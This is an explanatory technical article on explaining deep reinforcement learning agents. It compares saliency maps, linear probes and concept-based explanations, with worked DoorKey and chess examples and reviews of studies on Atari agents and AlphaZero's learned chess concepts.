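# Concept-based explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents, compared with saliency maps and probes

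## What a reinforcement learning agent is and what an explanation of it can claim

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action in an environment, which moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in total. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. Such agents play video games and board games, control robots and steer simulated cars. As with other neural networks, the reasons for an action lie in a long list of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the agent.

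The field of explainable reinforcement learning studies this problem. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the surge of interest to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers and finds no agreed scheme for classifying them. Much of the work produces saliency maps, images that show how much each part of the input affects the network's output. Other researchers train probes, small models that predict a property of the situation from the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers produce for a given input). A concept-based explanation accounts for the action in terms a person already uses, such as "the door is locked". A concept here is a property of a state or stretch of play that a person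 can name and check.

The concept approach began with image classifiers. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which let a user test whether a trained model relies on a concept the user chooses. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues added concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute the label from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) treats these models as the seminal work on learning from human concept labels.

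### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard mathematical description of an environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

DoorKey, a small puzzle in the open-source MiniGrid package, has all of these in a simple form. The agent moves around a grid and must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page lists seven actions, of which five matter: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or a step limit. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for success and 0 for failure. There is no separate reward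 for picking up the key or opening the door.

By default the agent receives only a 7×7 patch of the grid, with three numbers per tile for the object, its colour and the door's status. Researchers call this partial input an observation. Some papers, including *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024), give the agent a picture of the grid instead.

The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow time t:

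$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Two functions measure how good a situation is under a given policy. The state value V is the return to expect from a state, and the action value Q is the return to expect after taking a particular action there and following the policy from then on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

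V is the average of Q over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each.

Suppose the step limit is 250, γ is 0.99, and the agent is facing the locked door with the key after 15 steps. If it toggles the door now and then needs four more moves, it reaches the goal on step 20 and earns a reward of 0.928. The reward comes with the fifth action, counting the toggle, so the discount multiplies it by γ⁴, and Q(s, toggle) is about 0.891. If the agent turns left first, it has to turn back, so it reaches the goal on step 22, and Q(s, left) is about 0.867, only about 0.02 lower than Q(s, toggle).

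An agent has to learn such values from experience. Q-learning, a classic method, corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here s′ is the next state and α sets the size of the correction. In DoorKey, the first success raises only the value of the last move before the goal. Further episodes raise the values of earlier moves, first back to the door and then back to the key. A deep Q-network approximates Q with a neural network, and the agent picks the action with the highest output. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a value function together, so anyone explaining such an agent has to specify which of the two outputs they are explaining.

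### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

A classifier maps an image to a label, and a policy maps a state to an action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) points out that an explanation method that treats the model as a black box can therefore be applied to either one unchanged, as saliency maps have been. The difficulty in explaining an agent comes from the context around each decision.

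A reinforcement learning agent's actions have delayed consequences. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine a grid with coloured keys, matching locks and patches of ice that sometimes bring a large penalty. A user asks why the agent moved right. The agent may have picked up the blue key earlier and be heading for the blue lock, it may be pursuing a goal many steps ahead, or it may put speed above safety and so accept the ice. A saliency map explains the action only as a function of the current input, and they criticise it for leaving out plans, goals and outside events. However, a policy without memory does compute its action from the current input alone, so an earlier pickup can affect the action only if it changed that input, for example because the key is no longer on the floor. Delayed consequences shaped the agent's values during training. A saliency map can therefore describe the computation correctly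 without giving the reason the user wanted.

Successive states are also nearly identical. One step in DoorKey moves the agent by a tile or turns it on the spot, so a thousand consecutive frames hold far less information than a thousand unrelated photographs. Ye and colleagues trained a network to recognise concepts from a few hundred labelled frames. Their method normally discards some frames at random before choosing which to label. When they skipped this step, the share of wrong concept values in DoorKey rose from 5% to 20%, and the agent's reward fell from 99% to 78% of the attainable maximum.

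A reinforcement learning agent's policy determines which states it visits, whereas a classifier's test images stay the same however well it performs. An untrained DoorKey agent seldom gets through the door, so its frames contain few examples of "the door is open". As the policy improves, the mix of states shifts. How much this matters depends on the task. When Ye and colleagues collected all their labels in one round instead of several, concept errors in DoorKey rose only from 5% to 9%, but in a pole-balancing task the reward dropped to about half. A result about an explanation therefore holds for the states on which it was tested, and a different policy, or a single changed action early in an episode, leads to different states.

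### One DoorKey step, explained three ways

Take an agent that receives the picture of the grid. It holds the key, faces the locked door and chooses to toggle.

To make a saliency map, a researcher can blur one small region of the picture at a time and record how much the action probabilities change, or compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. In this case, the resulting heat map would probably highlight the door tile. It wouldn't show whether the door matters because of its position, its colour or the fact that it is locked. The map also can't highlight the key once the agent has picked it up, because the key disappears from the grid. Yet holding the key is half the reason the agent toggles the door.

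A probe starts from a definition. A concept is a function c from states to values, for example c(s) = 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 if it does not. The researcher records the activations h at some layer for many states, labels each state with its concept value, and fits a simple classifier, usually a linear one:

$$p(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

*Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* explains that the classifier has to be simple so that its success mostly reflects information readily available in the activations, rather than the classifier's own power. When the agent is at the door, a good probe would return "holds the key: yes" and "door locked: yes". The blog post calls such concepts "represented", but "decodable" is safer because the probe doesn't test whether they affect the agent's action.

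A concept explanation of the same step would be that the agent toggles because it faces the door, the door is locked and the agent holds the key. This explanation may use the same concepts as a probe, and the blog post classifies probes as concept-based interpretability. Unlike a probe's output, however, the word "because" implies a prediction about what the agent would do if one of the concepts changed. A researcher can test that prediction with an intervention, which means setting an input, an activation or a concept value by hand and observing the action that follows. Ye and colleagues show two DoorKey states in which correcting one concept value, whether the door is open, was enough to change the agent's action.

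### Explaining a finished agent, or building one that people can read

Saliency maps and probes are post-hoc explanations. Researchers make them for an agent that has already finished training, and leave its way of deciding alone. The alternative is to build the agent so that people can follow its decisions, for instance as a short decision tree or a set of rules; Saulières calls such explanations intrinsic. Concept explanations come in both kinds. In the built-in kind, the network has a concept layer, a layer of named concept values through which all information must pass before an action is chosen:

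$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

The concept predictor g turns the observation into concept values, and f turns those values into an action.

The choice between a post-hoc explanation and a concept layer affects whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the action. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the agent. Some methods train a readable copy to imitate the original network, and Milani and colleagues warn that the explanation then describes the copy, even when the copy performs well. A concept layer avoids this problem but can introduce leakage, in which a value named "door open", for example, also carries information that its name does not cover. Sinha and Zhang consider leakage the most fundamental drawback of the design.

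Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. "Why toggle now?" asks about one action, and researchers call the answer local. "It fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the goal" describes the whole policy and is global. Saulières puts explanations of a particular sequence of play between the two. One common global method shows a person a selection of important moments, where importance is the gap between the best and the worst action value:

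$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the DoorKey door that gap is tiny, about 0.02 by the numbers above, because the agent can undo a wrong turn and lose only two steps. A summary built on this measure could therefore skip the moment when the concepts "locked" and "holds the key" determine the action. It is just as easy to generalize too far from the door, since a concept that determines the action there may have no influence in an empty corridor.

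### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is that a concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the agent's activations on states the probe was not trained on. A stronger claim is that the agent uses the concept, so that changing the concept's representation changes the action in the way the concept predicts. A third claim is that a set of concepts is sufficient, meaning that the agent has the same action probabilities in any two states with the same concept values. The last claim is that the explanation helps people do something better, such as predicting the next action, finding a fault or judging when to rely on the agent. None of these claims implies the next, as three invented cases show.

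**A probe can decode a concept that the agent does not use.** Suppose a version of DoorKey gives the door a random colour in each episode. Colour is irrelevant to the task because there is only one door and one key, but the network's early layers pass it along with everything else, and a probe detects "the door is red" almost perfectly. A researcher overwrites "red" with "blue" in the activations thousands of times, and the agent never acts differently.

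An agent can use a concept that is not sufficient to explain its action. Suppose the researcher overwrites "locked" with "open" while the agent faces the door with the key in hand. The agent stops toggling and walks forward, as expected if it uses the concept. But when the same agent faces the same locked door without the key, it turns away to look for the key. The concept's value is "locked" both with and without the key, but the two states call for different actions, so "locked" alone cannot explain the agent's choice.

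Ye and colleagues describe DoorKey with twelve concepts: the positions of the agent, the key and the door (two coordinates each), the agent's direction, whether the door is open, and whether each of the four neighbouring cells is free. The list doesn't include whether the agent holds the key, but an absent key is coded as position (0, 0), which gives the same information. The list also omits the goal's position, which isn't needed as long as the goal doesn't move. An agent that they trained on the true values of these concepts earned a reward of 0.97, so the concepts are enough to play well. However, an agent trained on pixels might have picked up a habit that depends on a detail outside the list.

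An explanation can be complete and faithful without helping a person predict what the agent will do. A person could see all twelve values at every step, together with the exact rule that turns them into an action. In Ye and colleagues' agent, that rule is itself a neural network with two layers of 64 units. The person may still predict the agent's next action no better than someone who only watched the screen.

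An explanation can also help people even if the other claims about it are false. A made-up story about the agent might happen to lead people to the right predictions in the levels they were shown. Trust is an even worse guide, because Milani and colleagues caution that plausible but invalid explanations can increase it without any basis in how the agent decides. A study that measures only whether people trust the agent more therefore doesn't test whether the explanation helps them.

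## Saliency maps, and tests that change the game

Saliency maps are the most common explanation for agents that act on images. Methods for making them differ in how they change the input and which output they measure. These choices determine what a bright region means.

### Gradients of an action's score

The simplest map uses the gradient. If the network computes Q(s, a) from pixels x₁, x₂ and so on, the score of pixel i is the size of the derivative:

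$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network gives this number for every pixel at once, so the method needs little compute. It works equally well for the state value or for a policy's score for an action. Researchers still use it. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, takes the gradient of Q with respect to the observation, keeps the top-ranked pixels and masks the rest, to steer what the agent learns to represent.

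A derivative describes a tiny change in one pixel's brightness while every other pixel stays the same. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) object that such changes lack physical meaning and tend to move the image away from what the game could display. For example, a game may move a ball across the screen, but it never makes the ball's left edge one per cent brighter. They found saliency maps based on derivatives hard to read and proposed using a larger, more natural change.

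### Blurring one patch at a time

Their method blurs a small patch of the current frame and compares the network's output before and after. Let I be the frame, A a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M(i, j) a mask that is close to 1 at pixel (i, j) and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A \odot M(i,j)$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with a soft smudge at (i, j). Greydanus and colleagues preferred a smudge to a grey square because a square adds edges and colours that the network may react to. Blurring the ball in Pong mainly makes its position less certain.

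The score of the patch is half the squared change in the policy's logits, the raw numbers that the network turns into action probabilities:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Suppose three actions have logits 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and a smudge over the ball changes them to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The differences are 0.8, −0.4 and 0, so the score is ½ × (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.40. The same calculation with the state value V gives a second map. On an 80×80 frame, placing a smudge at every fifth pixel in each direction requires 256 evaluations of the network. Their agents also had a memory, but the smudge changes only the current frame and leaves that memory intact, so the map doesn't show what the agent remembers from earlier frames.

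Squaring the change removes its sign, so a patch is equally bright whether the smudge makes the chosen action more likely or less likely. The formula also sums over all actions, so if a smudge adds the same amount to every logit, the patch gets a high score even though the action probabilities don't change.

### SARFA: scoring the effect on one action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) shows the consequences in a chess position. The chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the move, but removing it weakens White's position, so methods that measure the overall change highlight it. A black pawn on c6 is highlighted too, because removing it improves a different move, bishop to b4.

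Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), handles these two errors separately. For specificity, it turns the Q-values into relative preferences and measures how much the chosen action â loses when a feature is removed, which changes state s into s′:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

For relevance, it computes the same preferences among the other actions only, P_rem, and checks whether they have shifted. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures the shift and is zero when nothing has changed. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

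$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\big(P_{rem}(s')\,\Vert\,P_{rem}(s)\big)}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose there are only three moves, with invented Q-values of 4 for Bb6, −3 for Bb4 and 2 for a third move. The table gives the Q-values after each piece is removed, along with two older scores. One is the drop in the chosen move's Q-value, which Rahul Iyer and colleagues used in 2018. The other is half the squared change over all moves, as in the blur method.

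| Piece removed | New Q-values (Bb6, Bb4, third) | Drop in Q of Bb6 | Half squared change | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | −1, −8, −3 | 5 | 37.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | 0, −3, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Black pawn | 4, 3, 2 | 0 | 18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Both older scores rank the queen first, and the squared change puts the knight last. SARFA gives the queen zero because removing it lowers every move's value equally. Without the pawn, the preference for Bb6 falls from 0.88 to 0.67 because Bb4 becomes a strong alternative. Between the two moves other than Bb6, Bb4's share rises from under 1% to 73%, which gives a divergence of 3.08 and K = 0.25. This reduces the pawn's score to 0.23, from the 0.35 that specificity alone (K = 1) would have given.

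To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA matched their choices better than the two older methods did. However, this measures agreement with people, and a program can find the right move for reasons that no player would mark. SARFA also can't highlight an empty square, since there is nothing to remove, although an open line is often the reason for a chess move. Because it removes only one piece at a time, it would give low scores to two knights that both protected the bishop, since removing either one would change little.

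### How maps become claims about agents

A saliency map must be interpreted before it explains behaviour. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces along the top. Greydanus and colleagues saw the far left of the wall light up on the value map and stay bright for the next 70 frames, and inferred that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

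Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check such inferences. Among 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents, they found 11 that used maps as evidence about behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, all of which assumed that a bright region was the agent's focus. Forty also explained the behaviour by what the agent had supposedly learned. Only three of the 46 had further evidence, one from maps of additional runs and two from experiments that altered objects in the image. None of the 30 claims based on gradient or attention maps had any.

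Some of the claims would be hard to test. One says that the agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation could disprove this. Similar claims still appear. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) interprets high saliency on an aircraft's target as a sign of the agent's "precision and intent" in aligning its path. But an agent that steers badly towards the target would also be sensitive to the target's position.

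### Turning a claim into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim in a fixed form: a set of concepts X is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. For Breakout this becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which results in moving the paddle to send the ball there".

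The researcher then changes the state of the game while keeping the concept in the claim the same. For example, mirroring the brick wall puts the game in a different state that still contains a tunnel. Blurring the image would not work, because it changes pixels without changing the game's state, and it may produce an image that could never appear in the game. Moving the player would change too much, because its distance to every other object would also change, and any of those distances could affect the result.

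ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games, lets researchers set the game state directly and draws a normal frame from it. Researchers then compute a new saliency map for that frame and average the saliency in a box around the object. If the agent has learned the concept in the claim, the object should be about as salient as before.

That last step is a debatable assumption. An agent could recognise a tunnel anywhere and still react to it strongly only when the ball is close. A change in saliency therefore counts against the claim as worded, but it doesn't prove that the agent fails to recognise tunnels.

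### Breakout and Amidar

The experiments used agents trained with A2C, a standard actor-critic method, and three kinds of saliency map: gradient, blur, and one that masks whole objects. In Breakout, the tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the wall left and more salient when they shifted it right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern didn't return. They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, so its appearance alongside the tunnel doesn't show that the tunnel caused it. They compared saliency but not where the ball went, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels where it usually digs them.

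In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to tell where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They followed the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged over 50 samples.

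The four changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, usually because it died early. The score's saliency stayed close to its level in the original game. Across the conditions, the change in saliency correlated only weakly with the change in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27), and only one correlation was statistically significant. The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, since altering the display made the agent play worse. But saliency was about the same for changes that ruined the agent's play and changes that did less damage, so the map couldn't show what the agent used the score for.

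The third claim was that the agent notices nearby enemies and so avoids them. The researchers based this on their impression that nearby enemies looked brighter in the saliency maps. In 1,000 recorded frames, they found little or no relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. One of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically significant link in the expected direction (r = −0.28). That link almost vanished (r = −0.03) when the researchers moved the enemy nearer or further away themselves, so the tests did not support their first impression.

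Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Their case studies show that plausible readings of the maps can fail when someone tests them, and their survey shows that almost nobody had run such tests. Three case studies on two deterministic games can't show that most readings are wrong.

### Does the map depend on the agent at all?

A saliency map that highlights objects can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two "sanity checks" for this in 2018. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and the other retrains it on shuffled labels. The map should change substantially in both cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both checks and still be useless for a given task.

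*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the weight check to five methods on four Atari games, randomising the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. Most maps changed considerably. The blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, although this layer affects the action most directly. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them barely changed this result. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely solved the problem. This supports the criticism behind SARFA with evidence that doesn't rely on human judgement.

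They also tested whether the brightest pixels matter most to the agent. Starting from a fully covered frame, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, brightest first, and recorded how quickly the network's output for the original action recovered. They measured both the Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and the advantage, Q − V, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's average.

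With black as the cover, SARFA had the best advantage scores in three of the four games. In Pac-Man it scored 1.70, against 0.06 for maps made of random numbers. The simpler method of covering patches did better on the Q-value in some games. Huber and colleagues noticed that none of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the game's displayed score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The displayed score is a good sign of how well the game is going but may have little to do with the next move, so a map of the value and a map of the action can both be correct yet look quite different.

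The ranking changed when the cover was random colours instead of black. SARFA's advantage score in Pac-Man fell to −0.74, worse than the −0.22 of random maps. Retuning SARFA to use noise made it the best method for random colours in Pac-Man and Frostbite, but it then dropped to about the level of random maps when the cover was black. A saliency map therefore measures how sensitive the agent is to one particular way of altering the image. The broader claim that the agent relies on a region needs support from more than one kind of alteration.

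More recent work finds that good test scores don't establish the correct interpretation either. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies neural networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the stop that the gradient method ranked highest changed the decision in about half of all steps, and far less often in networks with random weights. Two related methods performed equally well, with the share of changed decisions within 0.02 of each other. Yet the three methods highlighted different families of features, so a reader would explain the same decision differently depending on the method.

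All these tests measure only the immediate output. But many single actions, such as a wrong turn at the DoorKey door, have little effect on the outcome, while some small deviations ruin everything that follows. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) therefore removes the parts of a robot policy's input ranked most important, reruns the whole task from the same starting point, and measures how often the robot still succeeds. Rankings based on complete runs were better at identifying the inputs critical to the task than rankings based on the immediate change in action. When the robot received only the top-ranked parts, its success rate stayed low under every ranking method, so those parts were not enough to do the task reliably.

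### Where maps have exposed a fault

One argument for saliency maps is that they have revealed things researchers couldn't see by watching an agent play. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games, where the brightest pixel marked an expert agent's most likely move. They trained some networks to copy the expert with these hints, and others with random values in the same pixels. Both groups reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. They could tell them apart with saliency maps, because in all three games the maps for the networks trained with real hints had bright spots on the hint pixels.

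This is good evidence that a map can locate a shortcut, but it is an easy case because the researchers knew what to look for and where. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that they had planted the feature, and that this was the only finding in the paper they verified. In the same maps, some half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to follow the corridors and ignore the ghosts, which might explain why they ran into them. This led the researchers to check the reward and notice that being caught carried no penalty. The maps are useful here even to someone who doesn't trust them, because adding a penalty and retraining the agents would test the idea directly.

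Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this use of maps into a procedure. They total the saliency on each object over a fixed set of frames and repeat the measurement throughout training. Because the frames stay the same, any shift must come from the network's weights, not the size or colour of the objects. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with deep Q-networks (DQN) or the variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20% in those trained with the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO.

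The difference suggested that the first group would score lower if the bricks looked different. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the rewards of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell almost to zero, while those of the A2C and PPO agents barely changed. Changing the displayed score or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of them. This weakness was hard to see from the original rewards, since QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO. The main differences in saliency also appeared with three other ways of computing it.

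Here a saliency map led to a prediction, and an experiment on the game confirmed it, which is what Atrey and colleagues had asked for. But the result shows only that the agents depend on how the bricks look. They might use the colour to find gaps in the wall, to judge how far the game has progressed, or in some way that people have no name for.

A second study by Beylier and colleagues is less conclusive. Simulated arms had to press the correct one of four buttons. Arms trained with buttons that moved around showed more saliency on the buttons than arms trained with fixed ones. The researchers suspect that the arms trained with fixed buttons relied on their sensed position instead of visual input. Moving the buttons after training with fixed ones would have tested this more directly.

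Their procedure also needs someone to decide in advance which pixels belong to which object, and they acknowledge that relations such as distance and velocity are hard to label this way. No pixels belong specifically to the relation "the ball is moving towards the paddle", so a saliency map can at best highlight the ball and the paddle. It would highlight the same two objects if the agent had learned only that the ball is to the left of the paddle.

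## Decoding concepts from a trained network

A relation such as "the ball is moving towards the paddle" is true or false in every state, so researchers can label states with it and train a probe to predict the label. Much of the detailed work uses board games, because players have already named many concepts and a short program can compute the labels.

### Building a probe

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is one of the first such studies of a chess agent. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games.

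The researchers first wrote each concept as a function of the position. For the bishop pair, c(s) = 1 if the player to move has both a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts have numerical values, such as the difference between the players' numbers of pawns. Many came from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including pins, forks and details of the pawn structure.

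They then took 100,000 human games, removed duplicate positions, and sampled 100,000 positions to train each numerical probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right only half the time. A probe can look more accurate than it is if its test positions come from the same games as its training positions, only a move or two apart. This should have been rare here, because they sampled fewer than two positions per game on average.

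Next they ran every position through the network and recorded the activations h at one layer. Each of AlphaZero's 20 main layers produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. The probe gives each of them a weight:

$$p(h) = w^\top h + b \ \ \text{(numerical concept)}, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b) \ \ \text{(yes-or-no concept)}$$

The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the following sum small, while the network's own weights stay fixed:

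$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(p(h_n) - c(s_n)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w \rVert_1$$

The second term adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. It pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on only a small part of the layer. The researchers scored numerical concepts on the test positions with

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \big(c(s_m) - p(h_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m \big(c(s_m) - \bar{c}\big)^2}$$

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. They rescaled the accuracy for yes-or-no concepts in the same way, so 50% correct becomes 0 and 90% becomes 0.8.

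### What to compare the score with

A high probe score alone doesn't show that the network learned anything about the concept. For example, a version of DoorKey could have a key and a door that are each red or blue, with the key working only if the colours match. If one activation, h₁, is 1 for a red key and 0 for a blue one, and another, h₂, encodes the door's colour in the same way, a linear probe on h₁ and h₂ for "the colours match" can get at most three of the four colour combinations right. But if a later layer also contains h₃ = h₁h₂, which is 1 only when both are red, a linear probe can use 1 − h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃ to get all four right.

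The later layer holds the information in a form that a linear probe can decode. It adds no information, since h₃ follows from h₁ and h₂. McGrath and colleagues interpret their scores this way because a network cannot add information about the position that its input lacked.

The first control is therefore a probe trained on the raw input, which measures how much could be easily decoded before the network processed it. Each player's piece counts, for example, are trivial to decode from AlphaZero's input. The second control is a probe trained on a network with random weights. Such a network also mixes its inputs and may produce something like h₃ by accident, so a probe's accuracy on the trained network is evidence of learning only if it exceeds the accuracy on the random one.

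The third control replaces the concept with random labels. This control matters most when the same items recur. A probe on a language model can memorise a label for each word, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, and may then score well even if the labels are meaningless. In the journal version of the chess study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), probes for random labels scored zero at every layer and every stage of training.

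### Probes that are too strong or too weak

In the example with the coloured keys, a small neural network used as a probe would reach 100% accuracy from h₁ and h₂ alone, because it would compare the colours itself even if the agent's network had never compared them. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, but a linear probe can miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that is linearly decodable, and cautions that a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

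The penalty on the weights can also make a probe miss information that the network contains. McGrath and colleagues imagine a group of activations, one per square, that signal when the opponent's queen on that square can be captured. A probe penalized for using many weights may use only the activations for squares where this happens often, and so miss captures elsewhere.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) built a test case in which the right answer was known. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent a chess position with 32 numbers instead of 768. It reconstructed positions almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly all the original information. During training, they probed both the compressed and the reconstructed position for whether White has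 a queen. A linear probe on the compressed position became less accurate after an early peak, although the reconstruction showed that the information was still there. A neural probe's accuracy stayed closer to the accuracy of probing the reconstruction. They admit the example is contrived, but it shows that a linear probe's accuracy can fall because the network has changed how it stores a concept.

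### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing at every layer and at many points over a million training steps. They studied the network without AlphaZero's search, the part of the program that tries out possible continuations before choosing a move.

Stockfish's overall score for a position was barely decodable early in training. Its r² began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 after ten layers of the network. Many other concepts started to become decodable at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, their decoding scores typically rose through the early layers and levelled off after about the tenth. A second training run produced much the same pattern. The bishop pair became decodable later than most concepts. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes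 that it is clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

The deeper the layer, the easier it was to decode whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Detecting this threat requires considering the opponent's possible replies, so the network seems to plan a little even without the search. Many of the concepts that never became decodable concern pawns, and the researchers suspect that their probes struggled because there are so many pawns on the board.

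The timing also fits how AlphaZero played. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions from different points in training. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to valuing the pieces more accurately. He thought the improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps came mainly from better assessment of the king's safety.

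To connect the concepts to what the network computes, the researchers predicted its value output, its estimate of the game's result, from the concept values alone:

$$\hat{v}(s) = \tanh\big(w^\top c(s) + b\big)$$

Here c(s) is a list of concepts, and the fitted weights show how much each one contributes to the prediction. Material (the value of the pieces) and space had clear weights after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had clear weights after 8,000 steps, but these grew substantially only after 32,000. When piece counts were the only concepts, the weights approached the pieces' conventional values.

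The probe score for "threats" peaked at an early layer of the trained network and then dropped sharply, yet threats still helped predict the value output. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either discard such information after using it or store it in a non-linear form. A low probe score near the end of the network is therefore poor evidence that a concept doesn't affect the output. The weights don't prove that the network uses threats either, because it could be using something else that usually accompanies them.

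The largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score suggest that it had picked up AlphaZero's own assessment of the position instead. The two assessments agree most of the time, but in twelve of the worst cases the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did. In all twelve, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to anticipate the capture, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so it helps if its network's evaluation anticipates the capture.

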